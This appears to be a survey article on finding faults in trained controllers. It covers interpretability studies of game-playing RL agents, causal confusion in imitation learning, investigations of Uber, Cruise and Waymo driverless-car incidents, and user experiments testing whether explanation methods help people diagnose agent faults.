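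In an earlier study of a CoinRun network, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues analysed how the network detects objects, then edited it to change its response to particular hazards. They tested their analysis by checking which hazards made the edited agents fail. This is a demanding test, because an edit based on a wrong analysis would be unlikely to cause the predicted kind of failure. But the test concerned the network's response to hazards, so it doesn't establish what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

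The study also proposed a *diversity hypothesis*, that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. CoinRun's levels vary in layout and hazards, but not in the coin's position. If the hypothesis is right, this lack of variation may make the coin's role especially hard to read from the network, just as it kept the agent from learning that role.

### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

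*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that steers a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. The researchers could redirect the mouse by altering the network's internal activity. One tool was the "cheese vector", the change in this activity when the cheese is present. Subtracting it from the activity often had the same effect on the mouse's moves as removing the cheese from the maze.

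In a few mazes the two changes had different effects. The paper therefore treats "hides the cheese" as an important approximation rather than a full explanation. An investigator who tested only one maze could easily have found a perfect match and stopped testing. The maze agent's success rate would not have helped either, since it measures how often the mouse arrives, not which part of the network guides it.

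Researchers have since used similar interventions on more complex behaviour. In 2025, Bush and colleagues changed the internal plan of an agent playing Sokoban, which made it take a different route to the boxes.

### The brake light and causal confusion

Controllers that learn by imitation can also rely on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning ignores what causes the expert's actions, so giving the learner more information can make it perform worse. They found this problem in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

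*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the usual illustration of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on.

A policy that makes this mistake can still closely match the driver, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose engineers record ten minutes of driving at ten frames per second, or 6,000 frames. The driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each, and the light in each frame reflects the driver's action in the previous frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on gets two frames wrong each time, the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. It therefore makes 40 errors and agrees with the driver in 99.3% of frames.

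When this policy drives by itself, the car starts with the light off, so it doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the car never brakes.

The recordings can't reveal the mistake, but an experiment can. Let $\text{do}(\text{light on})$ mean that somebody switches the light on by hand at a random moment. For the human driver,

$$\Pr(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = \frac{580}{600} \approx 0.97, \qquad \Pr(\text{brake} \mid \text{do}(\text{light on})) = \frac{600}{6000} = 0.10$$

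The light predicts braking very well, but switching it on doesn't make the driver brake. The cause is the hazard on the road, which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes through targeted interventions, in which the learner either acts in the environment or asks the expert what to do in chosen situations.

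A short test drive would reveal this fault, but a test on more recordings would not, since the controller would score very well on them. In Pong, by contrast, even letting the agent play by itself does not reveal its reliance on the misleading cue, because the cue remains available and the agent still performs well.

The problem persists in larger models. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) lists several forms of it. Some driving policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some policies given past observations learn to repeat their last action. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each form has so far needed its own fix, apart from the general but labour-intensive remedy of repeatedly asking an expert, as DAgger does. The paper also notes that some earlier work attributes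 the problem to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In the training problem the paper analyses, part of the network can match part of its target exactly by copying an input, so collecting more data does not remove the shortcut.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

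| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays in place |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays in place |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays in place |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
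| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors therefore detected her in plenty of time, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. Driving systems typically use trained networks to label objects, so the unstable labels are the part of this failure most likely to involve learning. The other steps followed rules that engineers had written.

One rule discarded an object's previous positions whenever its label changed, so the software treated the woman as stationary after each new label. If the label lasted, another rule assigned her a goal typical of that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

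Once the software recognised an emergency, a further rule suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, if the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down only gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows when the last chance to stop passed. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but its limit on sudden changes meant that braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. In that time the car would cover about 26 metres and slow to 15 metres per second. It would then need another

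$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16 \text{ metres}$$

The total is 42 metres, and the car was that far away about 2.3 seconds before the crash. The software then predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, and it detected the emergency more than a second later. By then the car could not have stopped within its braking limits, though removing the one-second pause might have reduced the impact speed. The faulty path prediction was therefore the more important software fault.

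Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This supports the diagnosis, but Uber changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much each fault contributed.

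A test that scored labels one frame at a time would have counted the wrong labels but missed much of the danger, because it would not have shown that the system lost the woman's history each time her label changed. A test with pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks could have exposed the problem.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. Uber had also switched off the car maker's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. These findings are compatible with the software diagnosis, because the NTSB asked which safeguards should have prevented a death when an experimental system failed, and the label history explains only how that system failed.

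### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the accident for the company, and Cruise (2024) included a redacted version in a filing with a California regulator. It gives this sequence:

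| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
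| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent analysed the impact and the dragging separately. To avoid the impact, the car would have had to request braking at the moment she landed in its lane, and Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move. The system checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's path, but did not account for what would happen if they collided with each other. Exponent lists this failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor.

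The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the system used written rules to select a response based on estimated severity, which depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The system wrongly placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact, for which the rules specified pulling over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

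The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule. But the stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system looked for another place to stop. If Exponent's account is complete, correcting either the impact location or the map would have prevented the dragging, so each error would count as a necessary cause. Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

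Just before the impact, Cruise's system had repeatedly stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian. Similar unstable labels helped cause the Uber crash, but Cruise's written collision rules also show that the lost label did not affect what its car did after the impact. Those rules treated every object as a vulnerable person unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object.

The car made its final stop because one wheel was turning differently from the others, not in response to the woman. Her legs were visible in a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car could therefore have passed a test that checked only whether it eventually stopped safely, even though it stopped for the wrong reason. Tests with pedestrians in plain view could also have missed the fault, which appeared when a person was too close for the laser sensors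 to detect.

This diagnosis is based on recordings, calculations, documents and interviews with engineers. Exponent was an outside firm, but it relied on data from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent investigation, which is still open, concerns Waymo's driverless taxis. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, but some Waymo cars did not wait. In October 2025, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter that cited 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas.

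Waymo filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus would, in certain circumstances, set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The fault was therefore not a failure to notice the bus. The report also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, so a deliberate design choice may have contributed, but this doesn't establish whether the early start came from a written rule, a trained network or both.

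Waymo had updated the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistance centre: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed, and nobody was hurt.

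This incident looks like the earlier ones from outside, but a software update for early starts would not remove its cause. The log of the question and answer shows the human error, and also that the software had recognised a possible school bus with active signals. Investigators still have to establish why the agent gave the wrong answer and whether the car should have relied on it. An alteration test on the driving software alone could have missed the problem, because the deciding input came from a person.

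The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

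These figures do not yet prove that the update failed. The original fault may remain, remote agents may have caused some of the later incidents, or there may be a third fault. The number of incidents also depends on how far the cars drove and how carefully people looked for violations, so comparing counts from before and after the update is a poor test unless we also know how many buses the cars met. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

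Investigators can't assume that a faulty controller caused every accident. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, who had stepped quickly into the road between queuing cars. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, and the child reported minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

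### Faults that nobody reports

A well-confirmed case proves that a certain kind of fault can occur in a working controller, and that a certain kind of evidence was enough to find it. It can't show how often such faults occur or how many escape notice, because people write case reports only about the faults they find. Suppose there are $N$ faults and investigators find each with probability $p$. The expected number of cases is

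$$n = Np$$

Ten published cases could mean that investigators found half of 20 faults or 1% of 1,000.

The Waymo inquiry shows how much $p$ depends on who is watching. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it had one media report and none from the manufacturer, and it thought similar incidents had probably happened before. The bus in the January 2026 Austin incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. A city without such cameras might record far fewer violations by the same cars.

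Companies also influence what becomes known. According to the law firm's report in the Cruise filing, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise tried to show the regulators a full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Even an official filing may leave out the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers Waymo cars that hit gates and chains, lists the cause only as "NR".

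Research agents are easier to examine, but their faults can also stay hidden for a long time. Pong is one of the most familiar tests in the field, yet nobody knew that agents depended on the opponent's paddle until Delfosse and colleagues discovered it. We can tell little from this one discovery about how many similar shortcuts other researchers have missed. To measure that, someone would have to give investigators controllers with known faults and count how many of the faults they find.

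## Experiments on whether explanations help people find faults

In small experiments, researchers have shown people an explanation of a controller whose goal or fault they already knew, asked the participants to identify that goal or fault, and counted the correct answers. Most participants have been students or members of the public, and most of the controllers have played simple games.

### Four kinds of task

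*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several ways to test whether an explanation helps with debugging. The simplest is to ask people to predict the agent's next action. This is easy to score, but people can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who wrongly believes that the warehouse cart brakes for pallets will still predict every action correctly on an ordinary day. The task also can't be used to test explanations that mention the next action.

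For **goal identification**, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards and ask people which goal an agent is pursuing. The researchers know the correct answer from the training, but they must train another agent for every goal. In other experiments, people **choose the safer of two agents** or look for a **fault that the researchers planted**. Real faults are harder to use. *DiLLS* (2026), which studies how people diagnose teams of language-model agents, notes that real failures often have no agreed diagnosis to score answers against.

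Scores also need a baseline. With four possible goals, random guessing gives 25%, but people without an explanation may score differently because they favour some answers or work them out themselves. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action.

Many studies instead ask people how well they understood the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers object that this measures opinions, which can vary with the wording of the question and the mix of participants. Someone with the wrong theory of the cart may feel they understand it perfectly and so see no reason to test it. Such ratings are still useful alongside objective scores, because together they show whether people are confident when they are right.

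### Identifying the goals of Ms. Pacman agents

In October 2025, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four kinds of explanation on the same task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and the player can then eat them. Each agent had a different goal:

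- eat dots
- eat energy pills and blue ghosts
- survive as long as possible
- lose a life as quickly as possible

The last goal tested whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player, as they may have to when debugging.

The researchers recruited 100 participants online. Each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed one moment of a game with an explanation of the agent's decision. The participant then picked a goal and rated their confidence. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

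| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Confident answers (of 400) | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 | 271 | 57% |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 180 | 37% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 5 | 188 | 24% |
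| Guessing | 25% | 5 | – | – |

Only the video helped people identify every goal more often than they would have by guessing. Their accuracy with it ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the agent that hunted ghosts. With the reward forecasts, people recognised the agent that was trying to die in 50.5% of cases but did little better than guessing on the other three. The agent that was trying to die was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone.

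When given descriptions of the next action, participants were right about the surviving agent in 46.5% of cases. They chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions with this explanation, so they would have been right about this agent in roughly 36% of cases even if they had ignored the explanation.

The video's success is also hard to interpret, because a video of an agent's past behaviour is barely an explanation. The study had no group that just watched the agents play, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from seeing a similar situation rather than from watching the agents in general.

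### Why the saliency map misled people

For every goal, the answer people chose most often with the SARFA map was wrong. They tended to mistake the dot eater for a ghost hunter, the ghost hunter for a survivor, and the survivor for a ghost hunter. For the agent that was trying to die, the most common answer was "eat dots", with 37 of 100 choices.

Towers and colleagues explain that viewers have to infer the agent's goal from the highlighted objects. This only works if people and the network treat the same objects as important for that goal. If they don't, viewers will consistently pick the same wrong goal. A map also doesn't show how an object affects the agent. A highlighted ghost could mean the agent is hunting it, fleeing from it or trying to be caught.

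These results show that people drew conclusions about the agent's goal that the maps could not support, often with confidence. SARFA is designed to explain only the next action, and the results don't show that the maps were wrong about it.

### Overconfidence

Across all four explanations, participants were confident in 859 of 1,600 answers. They got 38% of these right, compared with 35% of all answers, so their confidence was a very weak indicator of whether they were correct. It was somewhat informative for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For the descriptions of the next action, "very confident" answers were the least accurate, at 21%.

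Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, on a scale from 1 to 5. The next-action descriptions scored 3.50, almost as high as the video's 3.56, although accuracy with them was close to chance. The reward forecasts received the lowest rating, 3.01, but had the second-highest accuracy, so a developer who compared these two methods by rating would choose the next-action descriptions, the less effective of the two.

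Some of the errors may come from the survey. Several participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no checks that they were still paying attention. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals badly, which would make those goals harder to recognise.

### Finding planted faults

Saliency maps had done better in an earlier experiment. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Breakout. One agent's pixels encoded the move that an expert agent would make, so it could copy that move instead of watching the game, while the other agent's pixels were random. The two agents' play looked nearly identical.

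The researchers showed 31 students videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps. The share who correctly identified the second agent's strategy as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. With the maps, 67.7% said that the first agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Watching the videos a second time may have contributed to the improvement.

A saliency map is well suited to showing this fault because the agent was relying on a part of the screen that should have been irrelevant, and people could see this without inferring a goal. The maps of the Pong agents gave no such obvious clue.

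In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues planted a fault in an agent that plays Space Invaders, a game where the player moves a ship and shoots at aliens. They hid the ship from the agent, which still learned to score about as well as a normal one. They decided against asking people to predict the agent's actions, because in earlier research people given explanations had sometimes done worse than guessing.

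Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and tried to pick the faulty one. They then studied counterfactual states of the game and tried again. Half saw altered screens that a neural network had generated, and the others saw the most similar real screens from a record of 25 million frames.

| Counterfactual states | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Also named the fault after |
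|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Real screens | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

Random guessing would identify both the agent and the fault 12.5% of the time. The drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance, but the real screens clearly did not help much. Many of them differed from the original in several ways, so people could not tell which difference mattered. The generated screens changed less, and they never moved the faulty agent's ship, which was a strong clue that the agent could not see its ship.

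However, *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) later tested the same generation method on the same two agents and found that only 17–18% of the generated screens produced the intended action. People had reached the right diagnosis because the network's output happened to leave the ship unchanged, and another fault might not be as easy to see. Helping people find one planted fault is therefore not evidence that an explanation method has high fidelity.

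### A randomised trial with world models

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest benefits in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change after an action. The researchers trained a second model to work in reverse, generating a picture of how the situation would have needed to look for the agent to choose the action the user expected. For the warehouse cart at second 1, the picture might show the stripe 8 metres away instead of 12.

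The agents made coffee in a game similar to Minecraft, with odd ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers tampered with the environment to make the agents fail. They randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. Both groups saw a video and four snapshots of each failure, and one group also saw a generated picture beside every snapshot. To name the cause, participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with four options for each, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

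| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unimportant object | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Blocked access to an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

Both groups took a little over three and a half minutes per failure, so the pictures did not slow people down. Because assignment was random and both groups saw the same recordings, the experiment is good evidence that the pictures caused the improvement.

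The pictures may not work as well for other controllers. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in an unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. The generated pictures therefore probably resembled the scene before the tampering, and participants could find the fault by looking for differences. An agent trained in many different environments has no single scene to compare with. A third group that saw a photograph-like image of the original scene, made without a world model, would show how much the explanation method itself added.

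### Disagreement over local and global explanations

xSRL's safety graphs add estimates of risk and reward to a map of an agent's typical behaviour. Shefin and colleagues tested them with 270 people, 30 in each of nine groups. A third saw only the local estimates for selected high-risk states, a third saw only the global graph, and a third saw both. An attacker interfered with the agent's actions. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They answered these three questions for an agent without protection and for one with a safety mechanism, and also chose the safer of the two.

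| Explanation | Correct, unsafe agents | Correct, safe agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.14% | 68.88% | 70% |
| Global | 60.37% | 73.7% | 84% |
| Combined | 60.37% | 77.4% | 81% |

For unsafe agents, people answered 163 of 270 questions correctly both with and without local detail added to the graph. For safe agents, adding it led to only 10 more correct answers out of 270, which could be chance. The result for unsafe agents, which matter most in a search for faults, does not support Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that the graph with local detail is the most effective explanation. They suggest that the local estimates were hard to interpret for unsafe agents because the risk stayed high throughout. For safe agents, people could see the risk rise and then fall after the agent reacted.

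The last column is weak evidence about explanations. Participants had already watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed and the protected one succeeded, and the study had no comparison group without an explanation.

Septon, Huber and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023). They analysed answers from 127 people about driving agents and 159 about Pacman agents. Participants judged what each agent valued more, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Those who saw decomposed rewards, a local explanation, did significantly better in both environments. Global summaries of important moments helped only in Pacman, and combining the two was no better overall than decomposed rewards alone. The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For an agent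 that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of participants who saw the combination identified the preference, compared with 44% of those who saw decomposed rewards with typical moments.

The difference in tasks probably explains most of this disagreement. A chart of decomposed rewards nearly lists an agent's priorities, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that it may have suited their question too well. A graph that runs from the start of an episode to its end suits a question about whether the agent will succeed. The minus sign in the Ms. Pacman forecasts also revealed an answer directly. An explanation method that works best on one task may therefore be of little use for a fault it displays less directly. The two studies mostly agree about combining explanations, since neither found a clear overall benefit over using the better of the two alone.

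A correct understanding of an agent may not lead to a good decision about it. Huber and colleagues (2023) asked 81 people which objects mattered most to three Pacman agents. Participants averaged 1.65 points out of 3 with counterfactual states from an improved method, compared with 0.8 without an explanation. But they were no better at choosing which agent would survive longer or score more points. Huber and colleagues note that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the cart brakes for the stripe still needs to know where pallets are left before deciding whether the cart is safe.

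Satisfaction was an unreliable guide to accuracy in these studies too, so satisfaction ratings cannot replace measuring accuracy. People in the Huber study were less satisfied with screens from the older generation method than with no explanation (3.20 compared with 3.77 out of 5), although they scored no lower. Decomposed rewards improved accuracy, but people were no more satisfied with them than with video summaries. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that a new summary of how several agents coordinate improved people's answers, but they showed little preference for it. In the trial by Singh and colleagues, however, satisfaction and trust rose along with accuracy.

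### What these experiments say about engineers

A 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), found that the main users of explanation methods in practice were engineers debugging their own models. None of the experiments above tested such engineers on a controller they work with.

Research with practitioners has mostly taken other forms, such as interviews. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often use explanation methods for reinforcement learning, in fields including autonomous driving and wind farms. They discussed their goals, the methods they use and the improvements they would like. Their answers are useful for designing tools, but don't measure how many faults the tools help people find. The test in *AgentStepper* (2026) is closer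 to real debugging. Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates had 12 minutes to find a bug in an agent that writes software. Unlike a robot's neural network, such an agent leaves a record that programmers can read.

Engineers might do better than the participants in these games because they can follow up an explanation with a test. Greydanus and colleagues did this when saliency maps suggested that their weak Ms. Pacman agents were not tracking the ghosts. They checked the rewards and found that the agent was not penalised when a ghost caught it. Rachum and colleagues describe a study in which people who could query an agent's behaviour repeatedly made worse first guesses than people who saw fixed video summaries. The first group overtook the second only after checking their ideas. A survey that allows only one look at each explanation would miss this benefit.

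Expertise may not prevent overconfidence, however. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants' knowledge of AI and of the game did not predict their accuracy, although the participants were all members of the public. Engineers also face a harder task than participants in the planted-fault tests, who knew that something was wrong and usually chose from a short list of causes. An engineer has no list and may be examining a controller with no fault. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false, and a test in which exactly one of two agents is faulty cannot reveal this problem. Suppose that 5 of 100 controllers are faulty, and that an engineer with a good explanation flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. On average, the engineer flags 4.5 faulty controllers and 9.5 sound ones, so about two thirds of the alarms are false.

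Rachum and colleagues propose measuring repair instead of answers. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes code receives a broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly before submitting a fix. The score is

$$\text{repair} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{sound}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P$ is the agent's performance, and the main score is limited to values between 0 and 1. If a broken agent earns 40 points, a sound one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 85, the score is 0.75. If the same language model reaches 0.60 without an explanation, the method gets credit for only 0.15.

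The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high and a traffic-light controller that trained on quiet roads but has to handle rush hour. Rachum and colleagues published the design in August 2026, before running the pilot. They expect at least one method to make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They also plan to compare the language model's verdicts with those of about 12 people with software experience, because an explanation that helps a program may not help a person.
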